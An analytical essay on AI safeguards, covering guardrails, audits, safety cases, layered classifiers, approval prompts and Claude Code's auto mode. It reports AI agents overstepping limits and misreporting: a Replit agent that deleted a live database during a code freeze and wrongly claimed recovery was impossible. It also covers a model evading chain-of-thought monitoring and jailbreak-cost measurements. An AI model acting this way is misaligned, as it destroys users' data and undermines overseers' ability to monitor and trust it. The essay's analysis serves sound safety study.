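# Whether guardrails, audits and safety cases make autonomous AI trustworthy or only add compliance work

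## What it means for a safeguard to make a system trustworthy

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some of these systems are software agents that read messages, run commands and edit files on an organisation's computers, and others drive cars. A system that asks for approval before every step is less autonomous than one that works alone overnight. Because these systems act, their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads their output, so the organisations that build and run them add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or detect harm from a system, or to make the system and the people behind it answerable.

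Engineers, regulators and philosophers disagree about what safeguards achieve. Some think it is reasonable to rely on an autonomous system only because of its safeguards. Others think safeguards mostly produce records that satisfy a rule and do little to change how safe the system is.

Suppose a hospital uses a software agent to maintain its appointment database. The agent books and moves appointments at the request of patients and clinic staff, merges duplicate entries and clears out old ones, so it has permission to change or delete records. Most of its mistakes are small, such as a double booking that a receptionist sorts out in a minute. But if it deletes the entry for a follow-up scan, nobody calls the patient back, and nobody may notice, because the entry was the only sign that a scan was due.

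The hospital can choose from several kinds of safeguard. A guardrail blocks, limits or changes what the system does while it runs. For example, the database might refuse every delete command from the agent's account. The term is broad, and the University of York, in *New white paper* (2024), asked whether guardrails are too simple a way to think about controlling AI risks.

A system is auditable if an outsider can establish what it did and whether claims about it are true. The appointment agent is auditable only if a record of its actions survives and someone other than the vendor can check it. An audit is an examination in which a person or body compares what a system or its operator did with some standard and reports the result. A system can be auditable without anyone auditing it, and an auditor can sign off a system whose records are too thin to support any conclusion.

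A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the agent, the main claim might be that its errors will not cause patients in the outpatient clinics to miss care. Smaller claims would support it, such as that the backups work and that staff spot a missing booking within a day, each backed by test results. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach, so in the hospital the argument would cover the backups and the receptionists as well as the AI model. Compliance overhead, finally, is the time and money spent on safety work that changes neither the chance of harm nor anyone's decision.

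### The case for safeguards and the case against

The argument for safeguards starts with people who have to rely on a system they cannot inspect. A patient doesn't know how the agent works, and the manager who bought it knows little more. The philosopher Onora O'Neill wrote in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that people learn whether a newsagent is reliable by going back every morning, but they cannot judge opaque institutions or arcane expertise this way. Complex societies therefore need indirect ways of judging honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, and audit is one of them.

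The argument goes further for autonomous systems because no test before launch can cover every request the agent will receive. Some errors will get past testing, and only limits that apply during operation can stop or reduce them. Without evidence that an outsider can check, the hospital must either take the vendor's word or do without the agent. On this view, it makes little sense to judge the agent's trustworthiness apart from its safeguards, or a lift's safety apart from its brakes.

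Sceptics can accept that safeguards such as brakes work. They argue that once an organisation has to show a regulator or a customer that it has been careful, effort goes into documents, which are easy to show and are usually written by people who want the system approved. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, observe that some safety activities neither reduce risk nor give anyone a more accurate understanding of it. People who believe in these activities anyway become confident without grounds. This can happen even when an organisation works hard on safety. Many major accidents followed large amounts of risk analysis, and before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA spent heavily on identifying safety issues while being strongly reluctant to believe that it had real safety problems.

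Useless paperwork also costs money, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that the money spent on a safety case has probably come out of some other safety activity.

A current complaint about AI regulation is that it is only paperwork, which can mean that a rule is useless or that nobody is following it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, overregulates and demands too much of the systems it classes as high-risk. In Raposo's view, the amendments of June 2026 mostly bought time, giving standalone high-risk systems until December 2027 to comply and those embedded as safety components until August 2028. Wilson (2026), in *A live operational risk*, an opinion piece in the trade press, complains instead that AI governance exists on paper but is not enforced.

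Neither side has much measured evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on whether safety cases are worth their cost. They say the same question is open for most safety activities because the effect is so hard to measure, and that this gap does not show that safety cases fail. Companies keep their safety cases private, controlled comparisons are lacking, and few funders pay for the research.

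### Trust and trustworthiness

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing trust with trustworthiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes trust, to a first approximation, as an attitude towards someone or something that involves real vulnerability. A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on for a given task, whether or not anyone relies on it.

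O'Neill's lecture shows how much trust and trustworthiness can differ. People trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents mistrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. These figures measure attitudes to whole professions, so they don't help someone decide whether to believe a particular doctor. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concluded that the sensible aim is to place and refuse trust well, not to increase it. This means judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable "in particular respects".

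That last phrase matters for the appointment agent. It may deserve to be relied on to move bookings but not to decide which of two similar patient records is the duplicate. A survey in which nine in ten staff felt comfortable with the agent would not settle either question. A first month without problems would not settle them either, since, as O'Neill says of people, examples of good conduct cannot show that someone is trustworthy in general.

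Some philosophers hold that nobody can properly trust a machine, only rely on it, but the distinction matters little for safety. The concepts of competence and reliability apply readily to software, and it is at least fair to ask the vendor to describe the software honestly.

O'Neill also suggests, in an argument sceptics like to use, that more accountability may have been the wrong remedy for falling public trust. Polls generally showed trust falling over the twenty or thirty years in which institutions built ever more elaborate systems of accountability. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls measure attitudes, so by O'Neill's own distinction between trust and trustworthiness, institutions may have become more trustworthy even as trust fell. The decline does count against the hope that more accountability will automatically make people more trusting.

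### Acceptable risk in European law

The distinction matters in practice in Europe, where trustworthiness has become a legal aim. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that Article 1 of the AI Act commits the law to promoting "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) objected that the 2021 proposal for the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

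The proposal secures "a high level of trustworthiness" through a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements before a system goes on the market. Those requirements depend on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and for whom, because engineers cannot measure acceptability. Under the proposal, that would mostly be the developer, who has a product to sell and, for many high-risk systems, could choose internal checks over an outside auditor.

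People can accept a system without it being reliable. A doctor may accept an unreliable experimental drug for a dying patient because nothing better exists, but that doesn't make the drug more reliable. The hospital might likewise accept a few lost bookings a month in return for shorter telephone queues. A patient whose scan booking is lost suffers the consequences without having had any part in that decision.

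The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still contains the wording that Laux and colleagues criticised. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges this. Their other main complaint was that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time and cannot be a label attached before sale. That complaint applies less strongly to this text, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management over the system's whole life. Providers must analyse data from after the sale and test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

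*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading. In it, the CE marking, the symbol that a product conforms to EU law, gives people who cannot examine a system themselves a proxy to rely on, and regulators oversee the certification. This is close to the indirect evidence that O'Neill thinks complex societies need. The marking can provide such evidence only if it reflects how systems behave, and nobody can yet say how well it does because the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

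### Two ways a safeguard can do real work

A safeguard can lower the chance or the size of harm. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and wrongly deletes a record in one of every 500, so the hospital loses two records a day. A check that catches three in four wrong deletions cuts the loss to one record every two days, but each loss is just as severe. If instead the database lets the agent hide records but never erase them, the agent still makes two mistakes a day, but staff can undo them once they notice. An audit can also lower the chance of harm indirectly because, as O'Neill notes, managers behave differently when they know that a bad report will have consequences for them.

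The other way a safeguard can make a system trustworthy is to give someone evidence that changes a decision. Suppose a technician compares the database each night with the previous day's copy. One night she finds two records missing and takes away the agent's permission to delete. The comparison prevents further deletions only because she acts on it. Evidence can also be useful after the harm, for instance when a log lets an injured patient show a court what happened.

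A safeguard that neither reduces risk nor changes a decision is overhead. Rae and Alexander use nearly the same test, writing that activities which neither reduce risk nor improve knowledge of it "have no safety value". Requiring a changed decision is slightly stricter than requiring better knowledge, because a hospital board can learn that its AI agent is dangerous and keep using it. O'Neill, starting from schools and banks, similarly asks whether a system of accountability secures more trustworthy performance and whether it helps people to place and refuse trust intelligently.

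A sound test often has no visible effect. Suppose the hospital tries the agent on 500 old requests and decides beforehand that more than one wrong deletion will stop the launch. The agent passes and the launch goes ahead as planned. The test was still useful, because a worse result would have stopped the launch. If the managers had meant to launch whatever the result, the test would only have added work.

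A document can also change a decision without being evidence of anything. Suppose every applicant receives a certificate, and the hospital, on seeing it, lets the agent delete records. Such a certificate is worse than overhead, which only wastes money, because it leads to a worse decision. So the result of a check must depend on whether the system is dangerous. According to Rae and Alexander, regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would equally have revealed any danger. Where that assumption fails, they speak of "probative blindness", meaning that an activity gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems.

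Rae and Alexander argue that probative blindness belongs to a particular use of a technique, by particular people at a particular time, not to the technique itself. For example, a log of the agent's actions shortens the time a patient spends without an appointment if the technician reads it every morning and restores anything the agent wrongly deleted. The same log does nothing for patients if it is stored to satisfy a purchasing rule and nobody opens it. If the agent can edit the log, a log that shows no problems may reassure the hospital when it should be worried.

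Approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse one proposed action, vary in the same way. A clerk who checks the patient's name before approving a deletion is a safeguard, but one who clicks "allow" two hundred times a shift may not be. Researchers have tested experimentally how often people catch bad actions at these prompts. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form. A short, honest account of an operation helps a patient decide. The long forms that doctors must use are often too difficult for the people who sign them to understand, and then the signature protects the hospital from liability without informing the patient.

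Writing a safety argument can also be useful in itself. Rae and Alexander mention that trying to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements may expose bugs in the design, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their own system better. A safety case can therefore do some good even if nobody reads it, provided its writers looked for ways the agent could fail and fixed what they found. But the writers may instead assume the system is safe and collect support for that conclusion, as an official review found had happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in 2006. They can then produce a document of the same length and format without removing the hazard.

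## How guardrails limit an autonomous system, and when layers add protection

The word "guardrail" covers controls of very different strength. A hospital that wants to stop its appointment agent from deleting records can withdraw the agent's permission to delete, have another model judge each command, or write "never delete a record" into the agent's instructions. Only withdrawing permission prevents deletion regardless of what the agent does.

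### Hard limits, classifiers and instructions

A hard limit is a guardrail enforced by ordinary code, permissions or hardware, so the AI's output cannot change it. When the appointment agent sends a delete command, the database checks the agent's account permissions and rejects the command, regardless of why the agent sent it. A technician can test the limit in a few minutes by logging in with the agent's account and trying to delete something.

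Hard limits are blunt, though, and cover only what someone thought to forbid. An agent that cannot delete a scan booking might still move it to 2090, which is just as bad for the patient. Hard limits can also be flawed. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, introduced a benchmark of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Restricting what an agent can change also does not automatically restrict what it can find out. A month after introducing the benchmark, the institute described an agent it had run in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

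An action classifier is a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Content filters do the same for text going into or out of a model. Typically a classifier reads the action and some of its context, scores how dangerous the action looks and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. It can therefore make distinctions that permissions cannot, such as between deleting a duplicate and deleting the only record of a booking. But it also lets through a share of dangerous actions, called its miss rate, and blocks a share of harmless ones, called its false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other.

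Suppose again that the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and makes two wrong deletions. A classifier that misses 10% of wrong deletions and blocks 1% of harmless actions would let through one wrong deletion every five days on average. It would also block about ten harmless actions a day, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false. Developers can measure such error rates, as Anthropic has done for the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code.

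Written instructions are the weakest kind of guardrail because only the model's training makes it follow them. That training has improved a great deal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 99.99% on tests in which users tried to override its higher-priority instructions. It scored 99.79%, up from 96.23%, when the hostile instructions came from outside material that the agent read during a task. This still leaves a risk for an agent that often meets hostile material. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would work is about 19%.

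How well a model obeys its limits also varies with the situation. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. But in September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other software depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

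### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit that wrote and ran code from descriptions in ordinary English. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

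The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but says the agent kept changing code during freezes. "There is no way to enforce a code freeze," Lemkin wrote on 20 July, in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He added that the agent had broken the freeze again within seconds.

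The app also used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent that could experiment on test records could also destroy real ones. Another warning would not have removed that access. Afterwards the agent wrote that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin tried the rollback function and it worked. Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and said this "should never be possible".

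Replit's main remedy was a hard limit. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it only through a read-only copy. SaaStr thought this separation would have prevented the deletion. It was less impressed by a new planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code, because the mode did not seem to enforce a freeze.

Permissions set a hard limit that blocks the agent's direct route to the live data, but an indirect route remains. The agent can remove a column from the test database, and when the user publishes the app, Replit applies the same change to the live one. The software flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so this safeguard depends on the user reading the warning.

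### Ranking controls by strength

In a December 2024 University of York white paper, John McDermid and colleagues questioned the guardrail idea and turned to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI. The image is misleading because a roadside guardrail is a single barrier at a visible edge, while an autonomous agent can go wrong in many places. Often the best control removes the danger well before any barrier is needed.

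Safety engineers rank controls by how little they depend on people or machines behaving well. The hierarchy widely used for workplace hazards has five levels. The first and strongest is to eliminate the hazard, which for the hospital could mean keeping old appointments in the database so that no one needs a deleting agent. The second is to substitute something less dangerous, such as hiding records instead of erasing them. The third is engineering controls, which leave the hazard in place but put a barrier around it, as database permissions do. The fourth is administrative controls, such as rules, training and sign-offs. The last is protective equipment for the people exposed, and the nearest equivalent here may be a letter telling patients to ring if they have heard nothing within a month. An instruction in a prompt is much like an administrative control, because it works only if the agent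 follows it.

Controls can also be extrinsic, meaning they sit outside the AI model, or intrinsic, meaning developers build them into the model, usually by training. For example, an extrinsic control can keep a drone from stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Suppose an AI model flies a fixed-wing drone, and a small conventional program sits between the model and the control surfaces. The program reads the current angle and calculates the angle each command would produce. If that angle would be too steep, the program substitutes a command that produces the steepest safe angle.

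A certifier can approve this limit without understanding the AI, because the argument covers every command the AI could send. The certifier has to check the program, the stall angle for this aircraft (including with ice on the wings) and the sensor that measures the angle, and confirm that the AI has no other path to the controls. Conventional engineering can manage these checks, whereas nobody can list everything a large neural network might do. The sensor needs particular care. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) mentions a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by software that handled angle data badly. The certificate covers only stalling, so the AI could still fly the drone into a building without breaching the limit.

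Medicine has fewer clear limits. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can make blood pressure collapse, and doctors raise it with drugs whose dose they adjust hour by hour. If a model recommends the dose, the hospital could cap how much it changes at once, because sudden large changes can be dangerous. But a patient who is deteriorating quickly may need a large change, and keeping the old dose is not safe either. Since no single number separates safe from unsafe recommendations, developers might also penalise abrupt changes during training. This intrinsic control can take more of the patient's condition into account, but the hospital needs evidence about the model itself before relying on it.

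### When a second check adds little

Every guardrail has gaps, so organisations use several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. OpenAI, for example, combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with classifiers around the model and later detection of abusive accounts. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals alone stopped 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The value of the classifiers depends on how many of the remaining 8.5% they catch, which can't be determined from their average performance on all requests.

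If a classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions, it will miss 100 out of 1,000. A separate filter with the same miss rate then misses 10 of those 100 if its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, so the combined miss rate is 1%.

Now suppose that half of the classifier's misses are shared, meaning that the filter misses them for the same reason. All 50 of these get through. The filter still misses 10% of the other 50, so 55 dangerous actions, or 5.5%, get past both checks. In general, the combined miss rate is *a* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*), where *a* is the classifier's miss rate, *s* is the fraction of its misses that are shared, and *b* is the filter's miss rate on the rest. In this example, the combined rate rises from 1% when *s* is 0 to 10% when *s* is 1, at which point the filter adds no protection.

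Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness does little to prevent it. If a third check had the same blind spot and otherwise missed one in ten harmful actions, the combined miss rate would fall only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of further checks with that blind spot could bring it below 5%. More checks also produce more false alarms. Two checks that each block 5% of harmless actions will together block nearly 10% if their errors are independent.

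Two checks can fail together even if different teams build them and neither affects the other, because, as Littlewood and Rushby note, some cases are intrinsically harder than others. Suppose 80% of dangerous actions are easy and neither check ever misses them, while each check independently misses half of the other 20%. Each then has a miss rate of 10%. But a quarter of the hard cases get past both, which is 5% of all dangerous actions and five times the 1% given by multiplying the two miss rates. The correct figure is that product plus the covariance, which measures how far the same cases are difficult for both checks and is rarely known. Experiments with separately developed programs have repeatedly found that their failures are not independent, although using different programs can still improve reliability considerably.

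AI checks can share weaknesses. Two models trained on similar data may find the same actions hard to judge, and an agent and its classifier may both rely on the same misleading description of a task. To find out what its second layer adds, an organisation should run both layers on the same dangerous cases and count how many get past both.

### A guard simple enough to be perfect

Multiplying the probabilities is justified in a special case, which Littlewood and Rushby took from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Sizewell B has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. The secondary one is hard-wired and does much less, and it is simple enough that an engineer might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

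Call the complex system A and the simple guard B. The trick is to ask how likely it is that B has any dangerous flaw, instead of how often B fails. If B is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety however long it runs, then the pair cannot fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. So the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

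P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Here *p*A is the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it needs to act, and *p*B is the chance that B is imperfect. The two can be multiplied because whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, which does not vary with the difficulty of the occasion. Given both probabilities, learning that B has a flaw does not change the chance that A will fail on this occasion.

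The result depends on several assumptions. The engineers must have chosen the right safety requirement, since a guard that perfectly enforces the wrong one does not help. The two systems must share almost no machinery, and there must be a safe state that either can reach, such as reactor shutdown. The simple formula also leaves out hardware breakdowns and treats *p*A and *p*B as known, but assessors only have beliefs about them. Seeing A fail in testing may make assessors wonder whether B's developers also misunderstood the requirements.

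To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C*, the chance of a cause that makes both systems fail. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B. They consider it plausible for a well-designed pair to have *C* at 1 in 100,000, *p*A at 1 in 1,000 and *p*B at 1 in 100, which gives about 2 failures in 100,000. If engineers then improved both systems until *p*A and *p*B were each 1 in 10,000, the product would become a thousand times smaller, but the total would only halve, because the common cause would account for almost all of it.

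Later work deals with uncertainty about the inputs. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo do not assume that beliefs about A and B are independent. Under their rule, an assessor who is 95% sure of the claim about A and 90% sure of the claim about B can be at least 85% sure of the resulting claim about their product. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a guard that is only "quasi-perfect".

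The drone's stall limiter fits this model well. Even if the certifier sets *p*A to 1, assuming that the AI will certainly command a stall, the bound is no higher than the chance that the limiter is flawed plus the chance of a common cause such as a bad sensor. The model doesn't fit an action classifier, because a classifier that misses, say, 10% of dangerous actions in tests is certainly imperfect. That makes *p*B equal to 1, so the bound is no lower than it would be without the classifier. The classifier may still catch many dangerous actions, but the hospital has to measure how many.

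A safety monitor can work exactly as specified and still do harm because, as Littlewood and Rushby put it, "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". In 1997 the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had flagged a data connection as faulty because it was delivering roll rates above 40 degrees a second, which the designers had considered implausible. The monitor was working as specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the automatic reset that the monitor triggered blanked the screens.

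Attempts to reduce false alarms can also make a backup depend on the system it is supposed to back up. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid unnecessary warnings. Littlewood and Rushby suggest instead monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight and seemed unlikely to cause false alarms.

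### How much effort it takes to defeat AI safeguards

The best public measurements of safeguards on frontier AI models concern deliberate misuse. Testers try to get a model to give forbidden help, for example with biological weapons, and record how much effort it takes. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on many harmful requests. The results show how well layered safeguards resist someone looking for gaps, but they are little help in estimating how often an agent will delete something by accident.

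The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later system's safeguards took more than 7 hours to defeat and required a new technique, a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. The institute links this progress to companies adding layers of protection, including safety training and real-time monitoring, but it still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

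Protection was also uneven. The same model could be much harder to misuse for biology than for other purposes, because companies had built some layers for that danger alone. Models that anyone can download were especially hard to protect, since the developer no longer controls the checks around them. More capable models were not reliably safer. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and the institute attributes most of a safeguard's strength to the company's effort.

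Tests in 2026 had similar results. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the result. The six hours is not comparable with the earlier seven, because the tests covered different kinds of misuse. Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure, since in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

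In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of attacks in dollars instead of hours. Its researchers ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal attack cost $58 for Grok 4.5, where it worked in every domain tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. They credit the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. But they deliberately held some attacks back and warn that a skilled attacker could do better, so a successful attack could cost less than these figures.

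OpenAI has since added another layer for GPT-6 Astra, a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. The company says this takes significant computing power. The monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks. Because the monitored model writes part of the evidence that the monitor uses, one change in the model can make it both less restrained and harder to monitor.

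## Human approval and automatic checks on software agents

An agent cannot run a command that the user refuses at an approval prompt, so the protection depends on the user's judgment. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners answer these requests, developers must assess both what an operation would do and whether it fits the task they delegated.

Both judgements can be hard even for an expert, because the text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command for clearing a project's temporary files and rebuilding the software. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove disposable files in one project and the original source code in another.

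### How approval becomes a habit

Users pay less attention to approval prompts over time mainly because nearly all of them are harmless. A developer who has allowed forty commands without trouble has good reason to think the next one is fine, and checking it takes time away from the work. Earlier research on security warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while trying to get their own work done. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view, and an approval prompt always shows them the agent's choice first.

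Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning developers will make them read the prompts.

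Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex and review plans more carefully.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, without considering safety. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes joint planning as the stage where developers and agents establish common ground, so we should expect some disagreement there. Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or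 chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People are also poor judges of how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects, and they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed. Tasks in which they caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others.

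A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the participants were reviewing code, not answering prompts. Still, an agent that usually works well has long runs of success between failures, during which its user may become less careful too.

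### How auto mode replaces the prompt

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, an action classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained the design in March 2026. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now lists it as the default for terminal sessions on every plan.

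Most actions never reach the classifier. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a bug and publish the result. The agent reads some files, which changes nothing, and edits others inside the project folder, where the developer can review them later. Auto mode allows both without a check, apart from a few protected files. Publishing takes a shell command, and the classifier reviews nearly all shell commands that can change something, along with web requests and connections to outside services.

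The user's rules come first. They can forbid a command, require a prompt for it or allow it without review, although auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to exempt the most dangerous commands. A rule that forbids a command always blocks it, in every mode. If the user only writes "don't publish" in the conversation, the classifier will block publishing, but it relies on rereading that message at every check. The message can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a rule for any restriction that must hold.

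The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Anything it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons through the case before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. It also means the classifier lacks some facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

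After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. In March, Anthropic ended unattended runs, which have nobody to prompt, when they reached the limit. Under the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent carries on working, so repeatedly attempting forbidden actions no longer ends the run.

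### An experiment with planted commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

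Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands planted early in a session but about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' decline may reflect which of them reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

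With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the testers behaved like ordinary users. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was destroyed, and a developer guarding a live system might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were more blatant than many real mistakes.

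Anthropic also ran the study on its own product, and its published account gives no false-alarm rate for either side. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode apparently did not get its score that way, since Anthropic measured a low false-alarm rate for it on ordinary work. The testers' detachment would need to have had a very large effect to reverse the gap of 75 percentage points. But 13.6% is not a good estimate of how often a careful engineer would catch a dangerous command on a system she runs herself.

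The results also suggest that a habituated reviewer would catch little that the classifier misses. Auto mode let 116 of the planted commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. That is well below their overall refusal rate, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Using both would have cut the misses from 116 to 110.

### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. It covered sessions the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those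 in auto mode.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checking each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work in which mistakes are serious, and would show more serious harm even if the two checks were equally good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

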